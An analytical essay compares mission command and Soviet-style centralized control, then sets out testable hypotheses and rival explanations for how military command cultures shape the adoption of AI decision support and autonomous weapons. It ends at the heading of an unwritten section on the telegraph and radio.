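# Do command cultures predict how militaries use AI? Mission command and centralized control compared

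## What are mission command and centralized control?

Mission command and centralized control are two ways of directing an army in war. Under mission command, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them decide how. Under centralized control, higher headquarters makes most of the decisions and specifies the method as well as the goal in its orders. Mission command grew out of the nineteenth-century Prussian practice of *Auftragstaktik* and is now official NATO doctrine. Centralized control was most elaborate in the Soviet army. Russia inherited the Soviet army's habits, as did, to varying degrees, other armies that Moscow trained and equipped.

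Mission command and centralized control differ in how they assign decision rights, meaning the formal or customary authority to make a given decision at a given level of command, or echelon. Echelons run from the company, with a hundred or so soldiers, through battalion, brigade and division up to the headquarters of a whole theater of war. Regulations define only some of these rights. A captain also learns from watching others what happens to officers who depart from an order and turn out to be wrong. An armed force's command culture is its shared habits and expectations about who may decide what, and what happens to those who decide wrongly. Command culture has drawn new interest because militaries are bringing AI into decision-making, and software that finds targets or proposes plans has to support a decision someone makes at some echelon.

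### From Jena to the German field manuals

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), the manual known as ADP 6-0, traces Auftragstaktik to the reforms that officers around Gerhard von Scharnhorst made after Napoleon destroyed the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt in October 1806. The historian David Stahel, in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, argues that those reforms prepared the ground intellectually but that the change itself began in 1858, when Prince William became regent of Prussia and gave Albrecht von Roon the job of reorganizing the army. A cabinet order that December told generals to oppose premature intervention by superiors, because it kept juniors from learning independence and left the superiors mentally stuck in their previous jobs. Prince Friedrich Karl, a corps commander who took up the order eagerly, recorded a story about a staff officer who was rebuked for calmly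 carrying out an instruction. A general told the officer that the king had made him a staff officer so that he would know when to disobey.

Practical pressures pushed the same way. Armies had grown, railways delivered them to the front quickly and along separate lines, and breech-loading rifles inflicted such heavy losses on dense columns that infantry had to spread out. A general could no longer see the battle. Suppose headquarters is 15 kilometers from the front and a rider covers that distance in an hour. If the staff takes an hour to decide, its order reaches the front three hours after the report was sent. The subordinate on the spot may know less about the campaign, but knows what is happening now.

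Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, built a method on this. He held that no plan is reliable beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, so commanders should issue only the most essential orders and leave tactical detail to those below. He argued that a commander who keeps intervening takes over other people's work, ruins their effectiveness and ends up with more tasks than one person can do. Under Auftragstaktik in its developed form, the superior gave the subordinate a clear goal, the resources to reach it and a time limit. The subordinate chose the method and could even depart from earlier instructions if the situation had changed, but was still bound to serve the superior's purpose.

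Many Prussian officers thought this reckless. The "normal-tacticians", including the generals Wilhelm von Scherff and Albert von Boguslawski, doubted that an army could mass its fire on a modern battlefield if every junior leader improvised, and they wanted uniform, binding procedures. The 1888 field manual contradicted their view. The debate continued in the military press, where the word Auftragstaktik first appeared in the 1890s. According to Stahel, the idea won the theoretical debate only after German officers had studied the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War. The 1906 drill regulations confirmed it.

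Historians disagree about how closely the German army followed its published doctrine of mission command. The American historian Robert Citino describes an unbroken tradition from the seventeenth century to the Second World War. Stephan Leistenschneider, who wrote the first thorough scholarly study of the concept's origins, found that it was a contested innovation and far from self-evident. Marco Sigg then studied how officers behaved between 1869 and 1945. According to Stahel's summary of his results, independent action at the lower tactical levels was the exception in the three Second World War divisions he examined. Radios and the habit of leading from the front let senior officers supervise their juniors closely. In 1944 a German training chief put the proportions at 95 percent adherence to orders and 5 percent deviation. Senior generals, by contrast, used their freedom to go well beyond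 their orders, and sometimes against the purpose behind them, out of ambition and rivalry.

The divisions Sigg studied were mostly fighting defensive battles on the Eastern Front in 1942 and 1943. Defense leaves less room for initiative than an advance does, so the finding may understate how much initiative commanders showed in 1940. Still, it is the closest look at actual behavior in this debate, and it fits Stahel's verdict that mission command never had a golden age. The German army practiced unevenly the ideal that modern armies have borrowed from it.

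### Mission command in American and NATO doctrine

Mission command is the modern Western descendant of Moltke's approach. The U.S. Army defines it as an approach to command that empowers subordinates to make decisions and decentralizes execution as far as the situation allows. The justification is still Moltke's argument that war is chaotic and no single person knows enough, or can decide fast enough, to make every important choice. The opposite of mission command is detailed command, in which specific orders state how to do a task and leave the subordinate little discretion.

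American doctrine bases mission command on seven principles. Competence comes first, because a commander can only delegate decisions to people who know their trade. Mutual trust means that superiors trust their subordinates to judge well, and subordinates trust their superiors to stand by an honest decision that goes wrong. Shared understanding means that everyone works from roughly the same picture of the situation and the same professional vocabulary, though they may reach different solutions.

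Mission command relies most on commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state that guides people when their orders no longer fit the situation. The U.S. Army wants commanders to write it themselves, keep it to a brief paragraph and make it clear enough for soldiers two echelons down to remember. Mission orders then assign each task by stating the result required. They give the mission, the intent, an outline of the plan, each unit's task and its purpose, and the minimum coordination needed to keep units from interfering with each other.

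The manual obliges subordinates to use disciplined initiative, which means acting within the commander's intent when orders have run out, no longer apply, or stand in the way of an opportunity. Subordinates should consider whether the gain justifies disrupting the coordination of the wider operation and whether the action serves the higher commander's purpose. They should try to contact the commander if there is time, but when in doubt they should act. The last principle, risk acceptance, is needed because a commander who punishes every good-faith mistake will soon have subordinates who wait for instructions. Commanders can delegate authority, but they remain responsible for what their subordinates do with it.

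An American example predates the doctrine by more than a century. In an April 1864 letter, Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman to break up Joseph E. Johnston's Confederate army, get as far into enemy territory as possible and damage the resources there. He added, "I do not propose to lay down for you a plan of campaign." But he asked to see Sherman's own plan, which Sherman sent within days.

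In 2022, NATO raised mission command from one component of its command philosophy to the overarching one, according to Sjøgren and Nilsson's *Multinational Mission Command* (2025). The alliance's formula combines "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution", meaning that the superior describes what to do without necessarily prescribing how. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, objects that this wording, read literally, delegates only execution. Every army does that, including Russia's, so the definition does not distinguish NATO's approach from Russia's.

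The defining feature of mission command is that subordinates can choose their method, change it, or drop a task that no longer serves its purpose, all without asking permission. Slogans often leave unclear who can make these decisions. For example, the U.S. Air Force's *Mission Command* doctrine calls for centralized command, distributed control and decentralized execution, which could describe a great deal of freedom or very little. Classifying an army therefore requires finding out which echelon has the authority to make these decisions.

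### Soviet troop control

Soviet military theory taught that war obeys laws officers can learn, and that a good staff can calculate much of a battle in advance. The Prussian-German school, as Stahel describes it, held that friction and chance left no room for scientific rules, so a leader could direct a battle but not control it. The Russian term *upravlenie voiskami*, usually translated as troop control, covers the whole cycle of gathering information, reaching a decision, planning, assigning tasks and checking that subordinates carry them out. *Upravlenie* is also the everyday Russian word for management and for steering a machine. The term suited an army that began drawing on cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things, in the 1960s and later built computerized command systems.

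Much of the calculation rested on norms, standard figures that a planner can look up, such as how long a trained battery needs to deploy and open fire, how far a regiment marches in a night, or how many shells it takes to suppress a dug-in platoon. The figures came from wartime experience and exercises, and instructors timed crews against them and graded the results. A staff can use the norms to work backward from the hour of attack to the minute when each column must leave its assembly area. The method needs units that perform predictably, because a battalion that does something unexpected, even something brilliant, throws off the calculations for the others.

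The correlation of forces was the central calculation. The staff multiplied the number of each type of weapon or unit by a coefficient for its fighting value, added up the products for each side and divided one total by the other. In an invented example, an attacker has forces worth 12 points along a 30-kilometer front, and the defender has 8. The overall ratio is 1.5 to 1, but a common rule of thumb is that an assault needs about 3 to 1. So the attacker moves 8 points into a 6-kilometer sector where the defender has only 2, which makes the ratio there 4 to 1. Along the remaining 24 kilometers, the attacker must hold with 4 points against 6.

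This is the best argument for deciding such things centrally. No regimental commander in the thinned-out sector would volunteer for that allocation or can see why it makes sense. Soviet commanders used the method in 1944 and 1945, when they massed more than 200 guns and mortars per kilometer in some breakthrough sectors. Careful planning also worked in defense. The American officer Lythgoe (2020) points out in *Beyond Auftragstaktik* that German initiative counted for little against a prepared Soviet position at Kursk in 1943.

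Platoons, companies and battalions relied on drills rather than discussion. They rehearsed a small set of movements, such as unfolding from a march column into smaller columns and then into an attack line at fixed distances from the enemy, until they could perform them on a brief signal. Drills suited an army of short-service conscripts with few professional sergeants. They also made detailed command faster than outsiders tend to assume. A regimental commander could launch an attack from the march with a few words over the radio, because the units below already knew what to do next.

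The usual Western view during the Cold War was that the Soviet system allowed initiative at higher echelons and discouraged it at lower ones. The commanders of armies and fronts (groups of armies) chose the axis of attack and when to commit reserves. In the last years of the Second World War, tank army commanders also sent detachments far ahead of the main body to exploit any opportunities they found. A company commander, by contrast, carried out his part of a plan made by his superiors. Soviet regulations did demand initiative at every level, but for a junior officer that meant carrying out the assigned task with energy and resourcefulness, not choosing a different task.

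This description generalizes about a large army over several decades, and wartime practice varied. It also resembles what Sigg found in the German army, where independence was also more common among generals than among captains. The two armies differed more in what they expected of junior officers than in this pattern. German training treated passivity as a worse fault than a wrong decision, while a Soviet captain who abandoned the plan risked upsetting calculations that other units depended on and could expect to be held accountable.

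### One river crossing, two orders

An invented case makes the contrast concrete. A force must cross a river so that it can reach a rail junction beyond before enemy reserves arrive. Here is how a brigade commander might put it to a battalion under mission command:

> About one enemy company holds the far bank in your sector. Its reserves can reach the river by noon. Seize a crossing site by 0600 so that the brigade can pass through you toward the rail junction. My intent is to have the brigade across before those reserves arrive. Any usable site will do. At the end we should hold enough of the far bank to keep direct fire off our bridge. You have an engineer company with assault boats and priority for the brigade's artillery from 0300. Stay within your boundaries. Tell me the site as soon as you have it, so that the bridging company can move. If you find a bridge intact, take it without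 waiting for me.

A regimental commander in the Soviet style, facing the same river, might order the following:

> 2nd Battalion, with an engineer company and a tank company attached, forces the river between the mill and the bend, on a front of 600 meters. Artillery preparation runs from 0420 to 0500. Leave the assembly area at 0415 by Route 2. Pass the edge of the wood at 0445 in company columns. At 0500 4th Company enters the water at Site 1 and 5th Company at Site 2. 6th Company follows at Site 1 at 0520. The immediate task is to destroy the enemy in the first trench and reach the road, 1.5 kilometers from the bank, by 0600. The subsequent task is to take Hill 112 by 0730 and be ready to advance on the rail junction. Engineers open a ferry at Site 1 by 0545 and a bridge by 0800. Change sites only on my order. Report when you reach each line.

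Suppose that scouts find mines at Site 2 and an unguarded bank a kilometer upstream. The battalion commander with the mission order goes upstream, if the boundaries allow it, and reports the change. The commander with the detailed order asks first, which takes time, perhaps too much. But the regiment has aimed its guns at one stretch of bank and sent its bridge toward Site 1, so a battalion that crossed upstream without asking could come under its own side's shellfire with no bridge behind it.

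The U.S. Army calls for tighter central control in river crossings, air assaults and the breaching of obstacles, because many units have to act in a fixed sequence within a short time. A real American order for a river crossing would therefore include much of the detail in the Soviet-style version. Subordinates decide far more for themselves in a pursuit, where units seldom depend on each other minute by minute.

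The most celebrated German river crossing, over the Meuse at Sedan in May 1940, combined mission command with centralized control. Heinz Guderian's panzer corps rehearsed extensively, and Lythgoe notes that Guderian's staff issued a detailed order to synchronize the crossing. One division used a matrix to schedule its supporting fire. The plan broke down when two of the three divisions stalled on the flanks. In the center, Friedrich Kirchner's 1st Panzer Division pushed on through the night without orders but in line with Guderian's intent, and by morning it held a narrow salient with no tanks. Guderian hurried armor across the river, and it reached a key ridge just ahead of the French counterattack. Kirchner's initiative produced the breakthrough, but his division had relied on central planning to cross the river and needed central coordination to survive the next day.

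### A scale, and the distance between doctrine and practice

Mission command and detailed command are the ends of a scale, and armies move along it depending on the task, the enemy and the quality of their troops. More freedom is not always better, and Lythgoe criticizes officers who equate mission command with pushing every decision to the lowest possible level. Lythgoe's example is the Israeli army, which adopted German methods in the 1950s and decentralized even further than the Germans had. In the Suez campaign of 1956, Israeli brigades fought almost independently, with little more than an intent and a mission. Some succeeded and others did not, but they failed to support one another and units often fired on their own side. The army then gave more control to division and corps commanders. In 1967, one division improvised its way along the Sinai coast while another carried out a tightly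 controlled set-piece attack, and both won.

Other things also changed between 1956 and 1967, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of command style. Lythgoe also argues more generally that intent coordinates people only while they share an understanding of the situation, and that combat steadily destroys this understanding. A force that never returns to central coordination therefore gradually stops acting together. Lythgoe proposes a cycle in which headquarters synchronizes and passes on the plan, subordinates use their initiative, and their reports inform the next round of planning.

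By most accounts, American officers rarely give their subordinates too much freedom. Lythgoe finds that many Army commanders control subordinates too tightly because they distrust them, dislike uncertainty or fear risk. Ryan Orsini, another Army officer, argues in The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019) that the Army does not practice the style of command it espouses. In Iraq and Afghanistan, it dispersed its units within a framework of mission command but in practice centralized command in pursuit of near-perfect information. When budgets shrank in the 1990s and 2010s, it centralized training as well.

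Orsini uses two terms from the scholar Eitan Shamir to describe what happens when an army imports a command philosophy. An interpretation gap arises when the army picks the elements that suit its self-image. A praxis gap is the difference between the resulting doctrine and what the army's officers do. Orsini adds a gap of trust, which arises because soldiers stop believing the doctrine when they hear speeches against micromanagement and then receive minutely detailed tasks.

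Lythgoe and Orsini draw on professional experience and other people's research, and neither measured how often American commanders intervene. General Townsend, who was responsible for promoting mission command as head of the U.S. Army's Training and Doctrine Command, gives more telling evidence. In the Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, he conceded that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere", and the Army rewrote its manual partly in response. NATO has a similar problem. Sjøgren and Nilsson interviewed 33 senior leaders in the alliance and concluded that its commanders lack some of the tools that help national armies turn written doctrine into habit.

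A manual is therefore weak evidence of how an army will behave, and the label "mission command army" is less informative than it seems. Better evidence is who made particular decisions, who had to ask permission, and what happened to those who did not ask.

### AI decision support and autonomous weapons

AI decision support is one of two kinds of technology that can change who decides. It uses AI to combine data, find targets, forecast outcomes or propose plans, while a human formally decides. For example, the U.S. military's Maven Smart System shows satellite images, drone video and other feeds on one map and flags possible targets, which an officer accepts or rejects.

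*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* places such tools along the OODA loop, a model by the American airman John Boyd in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts. In observation, AI filters sensor data and picks out anomalies. In orientation, it highlights correlations and risks. For the decision, it can simulate courses of action and estimate their results. The word "formally" in the definition is important because an officer who approves every suggestion still has the formal right to decide but doesn't exercise it. People under time pressure often accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, a tendency known as automation bias.

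An autonomous weapon also performs the last step, selecting and attacking targets without further human action once it is activated. Israel's Harpy, a drone with a built-in warhead, does this against air defenses. Its operators launch it toward an area, where it circles until it detects a radar signal of the right type, then dives on the source. People choose the area, the time and the type of target, while the drone chooses which radar to hit. Harpy dates from the late twentieth century and relies little on modern AI, so a weapon's autonomy depends on which decisions its users have delegated to it, not on how sophisticated its software is.

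## What would command culture predict about AI, and what do rival explanations predict?

Armies that differ in which decisions they leave to a captain may also differ in which decisions they leave to software, and in whose decisions the software supports. Stated this loosely, the idea cannot be disproved, because some cultural explanation would fit almost any use of AI. A testable version has to explain how command habits that predate AI could affect which software an army buys, and name findings that would count against it.

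### From habits to software

Training and promotion determine who makes which decisions in practice. Those people tend to write the requirements for new software, attend the trials and complain when it doesn't help them. So the army buys tools that help with their decisions and installs them where they work.

Suppose that in one army only a division commander can approve artillery fire on a new target. The division needs software that ranks targets across its whole front, while a company needs little more than a device for sending reports. In another army, company commanders call for fire on their own judgment. That army gets more from a tablet that shows each company which guns are in range and free to shoot. After a few years, the software also reinforces each army's existing rules about who approves fire, because whoever has the best information about the battle has the best claim to decide.

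Command culture may not determine which AI an army uses. A central purchasing office may buy one product for everybody, a foreign supplier may sell the same package to two very different armies, and soldiers may download tools themselves. A match between an army's traditions and its AI is therefore weak evidence that the traditions shaped the AI. The evidence is stronger if records show that officers requested or altered a tool because of how they expected to command.

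A popular version of the theory goes further and predicts which militaries will benefit from AI, as well as how they will use it. According to The Cipher Brief's opinion article *How Culture Will Impact the AI Race*, AI speeds up organizations that allow fast local decisions and acts more like a bottleneck in those that centralize approvals. But a centralized army could use AI where its culture predicts and fight better as a result. The article's examples are Ukrainian small units that improvised drones and countermeasures, and Western accounts of tightly scripted Chinese exercises. Neither example compares two forces using the same AI tool.

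Farrell and Payne, in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Culture*, expect strategic culture to shape military AI at the organizational, national and international levels. Strategic culture is broader than command culture and includes inherited beliefs about when and how to use force. Farrell and Payne see early signs of its influence in the differences between American, Russian and Chinese AI. They also think that groups of states and scientific communities may come to agree on which uses of AI are effective and appropriate, and that AI may in turn change strategic cultures.

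These additions make the theory more realistic but harder to refute. If two armies use AI differently, national culture can explain it, and if they use it alike, a shared professional culture can. A researcher can avoid this problem only by choosing which level of culture to test before comparing the armies. Command culture belongs to an armed force, and often to a single service within it, so the theory should be tested at that level. AI can also change the culture that is supposed to explain its use. After an army has used AI for ten years, some of its habits may come from the software, and a researcher who measures its culture then may mistake those habits for the reason the army uses AI as it does.

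### Three outcomes to compare

The theory makes predictions about which level of command receives AI decision support, whether decision rights move up or down, and how much authority commanders give to machines.

Culture can influence where an army puts its AI because the technology can work in more than one place. Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* describes reasons to centralize AI and reasons to distribute it. Cloud computing concentrates powerful models and scarce technicians at a few sites, which suits a large headquarters. But the analytics firm Royce GEO has field-tested object-recognition software on portable computers that download satellite images through Starlink, which suits a small unit. Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, suggests that AI could let a forward command post plan complex operations without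 a large staff.

Command culture predicts that a centralized force will equip its highest headquarters first and connect lower units mainly so that they can send data up and receive orders. It predicts that a mission-command force will give battalions and companies tools for making their own plans. Both kinds of force could give lower units similar software, so a better test than which units have it is whether subordinates may ask it their own questions and act on the answers without approval. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025), for example, proposes a system for mission command in which AI condenses field data as it moves up the chain and distills guidance for the troops. A centralized army could use much the same system to collect reports and send out instructions.

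The theory predicts that AI will reinforce the way an army already distributes decision rights. These rights should move up in a centralized force and stay low, or move lower, in a mission-command force. Each army has to be compared with itself before it adopted AI. In an army whose captains already decide almost nothing, a lasting shift of decision rights downward would be evidence against the theory, but a lack of change would not, because the captains have few rights left to lose.

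Decision rights can also move into the software. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, a 2026 paper, deals with AI that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. When such a system picks which sources to consult, it determines what information the commander reasons from, a decision right that often nobody explicitly gave it. Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy's Complaint* raises the related worry that if commanders at every echelon rely on AI, the army may become centralized within an imperfect model. Battalion commanders could each be free to decide and still do much the same thing because they all consult the same model.

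The authority given to machines is easiest to measure as a set of permissions, which specify what a system may do without human approval, against which targets, in what area and for how long, and which officer can switch that mode on. Permissions don't capture the influence that machines gain through automation bias, which can arise even in an army that has formally delegated nothing to them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people with a highly but not perfectly reliable aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with none. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its advice against their training and against other, fully reliable indicators.

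### Do distrustful commanders prefer machines?

Command culture makes fairly clear predictions about echelons and decision rights, but not about how much authority machines will get. A headquarters that distrusts its subordinates might welcome machines as replacements for them, or it might reject machines because it doubts it could control them either.

Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) argued that autocracies will find it attractive to pass some military decisions to algorithms because they do not trust their people. Horowitz's 2026 article explains why replacing people could appeal to them. A fighter squadron needs pilots, who could turn their weapons on the regime. With remotely piloted or AI-enabled forces, a small group of loyalists could run large robotic units from command posts that the regime controls. An autocrat might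 also use algorithms to reduce the number of people involved in carrying out a nuclear launch order.

Horowitz also makes the opposite argument in the same article. Autocrats who want to centralize the use of force may at first be skeptical of AI because they do not want to delegate power to machines either, but he thinks distrust of their own people could, all else being equal, lead them to embrace it more and more. He is reasoning from incentives, mainly about nuclear weapons, and acknowledges that there is too little evidence so far for an empirical assessment.

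Autocracy also does not always mean centralized command. The German army practiced Auftragstaktik, unevenly, under Hitler. In Breaking Defense, the China specialist Dean Cheng calls it ahistorical to assume that authoritarian states cannot innovate, since Nazi Germany developed rockets, assault rifles and the Blitzkrieg. Extending Horowitz's argument to command culture requires knowing why senior commanders distrust their subordinates. If they doubt their subordinates' loyalty, the argument predicts that machines will replace people first around the capital and in the nuclear forces, where a mutiny would be most dangerous. If the concern is competence, it predicts that machines will take over frontline jobs that poorly trained soldiers do badly.

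The type of machine may also matter. A fixed program that does exactly what its instructions specify would be ideal for Soviet-style planning, while a learning system that behaves unexpectedly in new conditions could disrupt a plan as much as an improvising battalion. A centralized army might therefore accept a great deal of automation but reject the more adaptive kinds.

Mission command is no easier to extend to machines. Officers used to delegating by intent might give a machine the same sort of task. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes machines as moving from tools toward teammates, but questions whether every principle of mission command applies to them. Mutual trust is a clear problem. A commander who trusts a lieutenant has usually trained with that lieutenant, expects an honest report when something goes wrong and may have to defend the lieutenant's mistake. A machine's reliability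 is a different basis for trust.

Some evidence suggests that soldiers' trust is personal. Horowitz cites a survey by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider in which troops calling for air support preferred aircraft with a pilot on board to drones, even when the capabilities were identical. But people flew those drones remotely, so the preference was about the pilot's distance from the fight and is only indirect evidence about autonomous weapons. Horowitz treats it as an example of a trust gap, a stage in which users underrate a technology that already works, and expects experience to narrow such gaps. If trust is personal, though, the preference should survive long experience with reliable machines.

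In its general form, the theory is compatible with high or low machine authority in either kind of army, so neither result supports it. More specific versions can be tested. If machines replace distrusted people, machines should gain authority as junior officers lose it. If headquarters sees machines as a threat to its control, it should require a more senior officer to approve an autonomous weapon than a comparable crewed one. If the habit of delegation extends to machines, junior commanders in a mission-command force should be able to switch on autonomous modes. If trust in that force depends on personal relationships, they should hesitate to use a machine even when it performs as well as a human they would trust.

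Differences that look cultural can have other causes. In 2016 Robin Rand, then the head of the U.S. Air Force's Global Strike Command, wanted crews aboard the new B-21 bomber because of its nuclear mission. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry nuclear weapons. That contrast fits the replacement argument, but Horowitz suggests another explanation. Russia considers itself weaker in conventional forces, so it may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a conflict. More generally, states that doubt their nuclear forces would survive a first strike have more reason to accept the risks of automation.

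### What institutions make it possible to automate

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Jon Lindsay (2023) explains military automation by the nature of the task. He divides decision-making into data, prediction, judgment and action. Machine learning automates prediction, which here means filling in missing information. It can estimate the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much someone minds getting wet. As prediction becomes easier, good data and sound judgment become more valuable.

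An organization may be able to automate a decision fully if it can specify in advance that it will do Y whenever X happens, and if it has plenty of data for recognizing X. Lindsay reviews eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell consider favorable to machine learning, including clear goals, large data sets and a problem that does not change quickly. War seldom meets these conditions. But armies have standards, procedures and agreed aims for many of their tasks, and Lindsay argues that the degree of such institutionalization explains how far automation can succeed. Logistics, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis are therefore better candidates for automation than combat command.

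Part of this argument is out of date. Another of the eight conditions is that a task should not need long chains of reasoning or broad background knowledge, and newer AI systems handle both far better than those of 2023 did. But they still cannot supply data from a war that has not happened, or settle a dispute within a government about what it is fighting for.

Lindsay's account predicts that the use of AI will vary more between tasks within one army than between armies doing the same task. An army that lets software schedule its spare parts but not choose its axis of attack would fit this prediction, whatever its command traditions. Lindsay's account can also predict the same result as command culture, but for a different reason. Soviet staffs had already reduced much of their work to norms and calculations, which is what a programmer needs. If an army that inherited those methods automates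 its headquarters first, the cause could be its standardized procedures rather than distrust of junior officers.

Standardization helps less when the software breaks down. Lindsay cites David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on Reagan's missile defense program. Parnas observed that military software becomes reliable only by being changed in the field. He recalled that programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter and that trucks in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. Lindsay concludes that armies using AI should empower their people to adapt and repair it. AI may therefore be easier to install in a detailed-command army but easier to keep working in a mission-command army after the enemy changes tactics.

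### Coups, combat, technology and the services

Fear of a coup is the main political explanation that competes with command culture. Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, argues that rulers organize their armies against whatever most threatens their rule, and that a coup usually seems more urgent than a foreign enemy. Because officers who can fight well can also seize power, rulers who fear a coup promote loyal officers over able ones, restrict training, require headquarters to approve even tactical decisions and discourage officers from sharing information with one another. Rulers who feel secure at home can do the reverse, and have reason to if they face a strong enemy or want to conquer territory.

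Talmadge does not discuss AI, but the theory extends to it easily. A shared digital map helps units fight, but it could also help officers plot a coup. A regime that fears a coup would therefore keep such a map in a few loyal headquarters, connect important units directly to the leader and use AI to watch its own officers. It would want machines to replace unreliable soldiers, but not if they gave an ambitious general a robotic army. Many autocrats also maintain rival forces so that no single one can overthrow them, and Horowitz notes that running everything through centralized AI would conflict with that practice. Horowitz thinks Leninist regimes such as China are less inclined to maintain rival forces and therefore more inclined to centralize.

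The timing of change can help separate fear from culture, because a ruler's fears can change in a year while habits change slowly. Talmadge classes the Soviet Union of 1937 to 1941 with the coup-fearing regimes, but notes that Stalin pushed for more effective practices as Nazi Germany became the greater threat. Stalin inherited no new military tradition in those years, which counts against culture as the whole explanation. Talmadge also compares North and South Vietnam from 1954 to 1975 and finds that the North's practices were close to the conventional-war ideal, so a communist party-state does not have to centralize every decision.

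Stalin's change of course could equally be a response to battlefield pressure, which is a rival explanation to command culture. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, told Breaking Defense that a typical American command post, with its tents, vehicles and antennas, would survive only minutes on the Russian-Ukrainian front. Armies that face this threat have to disperse their headquarters, and jamming cuts the small posts off from one another. Dispersal and jamming both push computing and decisions toward the front. Jamming also encourages autonomy, because a remotely piloted drone that loses its link must either abort its mission or continue by itself.

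Battlefield pressure does not always move decisions down to lower-level commanders. Kott also points out that missiles and cyberattacks launched from thousands of miles apart can converge on one target only if a higher headquarters coordinates them. So the prediction depends on whether communications survive. If battlefield pressure drives how armies use AI, two enemies in the same war should come to use it more similarly over time, and one army should use it differently on a heavily jammed front than on a quiet one.

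Access to technology could explain much of how militaries use AI, regardless of command culture. Horowitz's 2018 article applies what he calls adoption capacity theory, under which the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organization has to change to use it. Training an algorithm can take expensive computing, but running it takes much less, and commercial products spread faster than purely military ones. Rich countries with small populations, such as Australia and Canada, have a reason to replace soldiers with machines whatever their traditions. On this view, armies with similar budgets and suppliers should end up with similar AI.

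History suggests that access to technology is seldom enough. Horowitz points out that all of Europe had railroads, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time in the mid-nineteenth century, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them. This supports an explanation based on organization, though it does not show that Auftragstaktik was the reason Prussia was first.

Services within one country can also differ more than their shared doctrine suggests. The U.S. Air Force professes mission command but directs its air campaigns from large operations centers. According to Horowitz's 2018 article, it has also been relatively hesitant to invest in uncrewed aircraft because fighter pilots dominate it. Project Maven, an American program that began by using AI to analyze drone video, was easier to accept because it did not threaten anyone's high-status job. If service interests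 drive the use of AI, an air force should resemble foreign air forces more than its own country's army. Comparing the Russian army with the U.S. Air Force would not separate the effects of command culture from those of service interests.

### Measuring command culture before looking at AI

It is circular to infer a centralized culture from centralized AI and then use that culture to explain the AI. Horowitz acknowledges this risk in cultural arguments, because it is hard to know whether an organization can adopt a technology until it has tried. He points to Emily Goldman's work on the Ottoman Empire as a reason to develop separate measures of cultural openness. For command culture, the evidence should come from training, promotion and observed delegation, and should predate the AI, which for the United States means before Project Maven began in 2017.

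Researchers can use training records to check whether exercises include an opponent who is free to surprise the participants, and whether instructors penalize a lieutenant more for changing the plan or for doing nothing. To study promotion, they can compare the careers of officers who departed from an order in good faith and turned out to be wrong with those of officers who waited for instructions. They can best observe delegation through specific decisions that every army has to make, such as shifting artillery fire, changing a route or withdrawing from a position. For each decision, they can record which echelon made it in practice and how long any request for permission took.

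Researchers should code command culture separately for each service, echelon and type of decision. An army might let lieutenants plan their own patrols but require brigade commanders to clear every airstrike with a general. An overall score would put this army somewhere in the middle and predict very little. Coding each type of decision separately yields two testable predictions: software for planning patrols should go to the lieutenants, and software for choosing airstrikes should go to the general's headquarters. The researchers doing the coding should not know how the army uses AI.

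Fear of coups has to be measured separately from promotion and centralization, because either command culture or fear of coups could explain those. Talmadge uses two indicators that are separate from how an army commands. One is the strength of the regime's political institutions, which tend to be weak under personal rule and military dictatorship. The other is the history between rulers and officers, especially any coup attempt in living memory.

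The explanations often agree in the most obvious cases. Command culture and Talmadge both predict that a centralized army serving an insecure dictator should keep AI at the top of the chain of command, so finding this would not favor either explanation. Comparing two armies with similar traditions and different rulers, or enemies with different traditions on the same battlefield, can reveal more. The table lists what each explanation predicts and what would count against it.

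| Explanation | Echelon that receives AI decision support | Direction of decision rights | Authority given to machines | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command culture: mission-command force | Battalions and companies, with freedom to act on the results | Stay low or move down | High if the habit of delegation extends to machines; low if trust is personal | Headquarters keeps the tools and takes over decisions that juniors used to make |
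| Command culture: centralized force | Highest headquarters first; lower units send data and receive orders | Up | High if machines replace distrusted people, as Horowitz suggests for autocracies; low if headquarters fears losing control | Juniors gain tools and lasting freedom to use them without strong battlefield pressure |
| Institutions (Lindsay) | Whichever echelon handles standardized tasks with good data | Depends on the task | High for routine tasks; low where goals are unclear or disputed | Armies with equally good data and procedures automate the same task to very different degrees |
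| Fear of coups (Talmadge) | Loyal headquarters and units close to the ruler | Up, sometimes bypassing the normal chain of command | High where machines replace unreliable soldiers; low where they would strengthen a possible rival | A regime at high risk of a coup gives field commanders shared data and real authority |
| Battlefield pressure | Small, dispersed posts when headquarters are easy to hit | Down when links fail; up when links hold and strikes need coordination | Rises with jamming and the speed of combat | Enemies under the same pressure remain far apart for years |
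| Access to technology | Wherever the army can afford hardware and connections | No fixed direction | Rises as reliable systems become affordable | Armies with the same technology use it in lastingly different ways |
| Differences between services | Varies by service, such as operations centers in air forces | Follows each service's existing practice | Low where machines threaten high-status jobs | All of a country's services use AI alike and differ from their foreign counterparts |

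## Did command culture predict how earlier information technology was used?

Several earlier technologies let armies watch or direct distant troops, and historians know how armies used them. If command culture predicts that use, armies that delegate should have used the technologies mainly to share information, while armies that centralize should have used them to take decisions away from the front.

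### The telegraph and the radio

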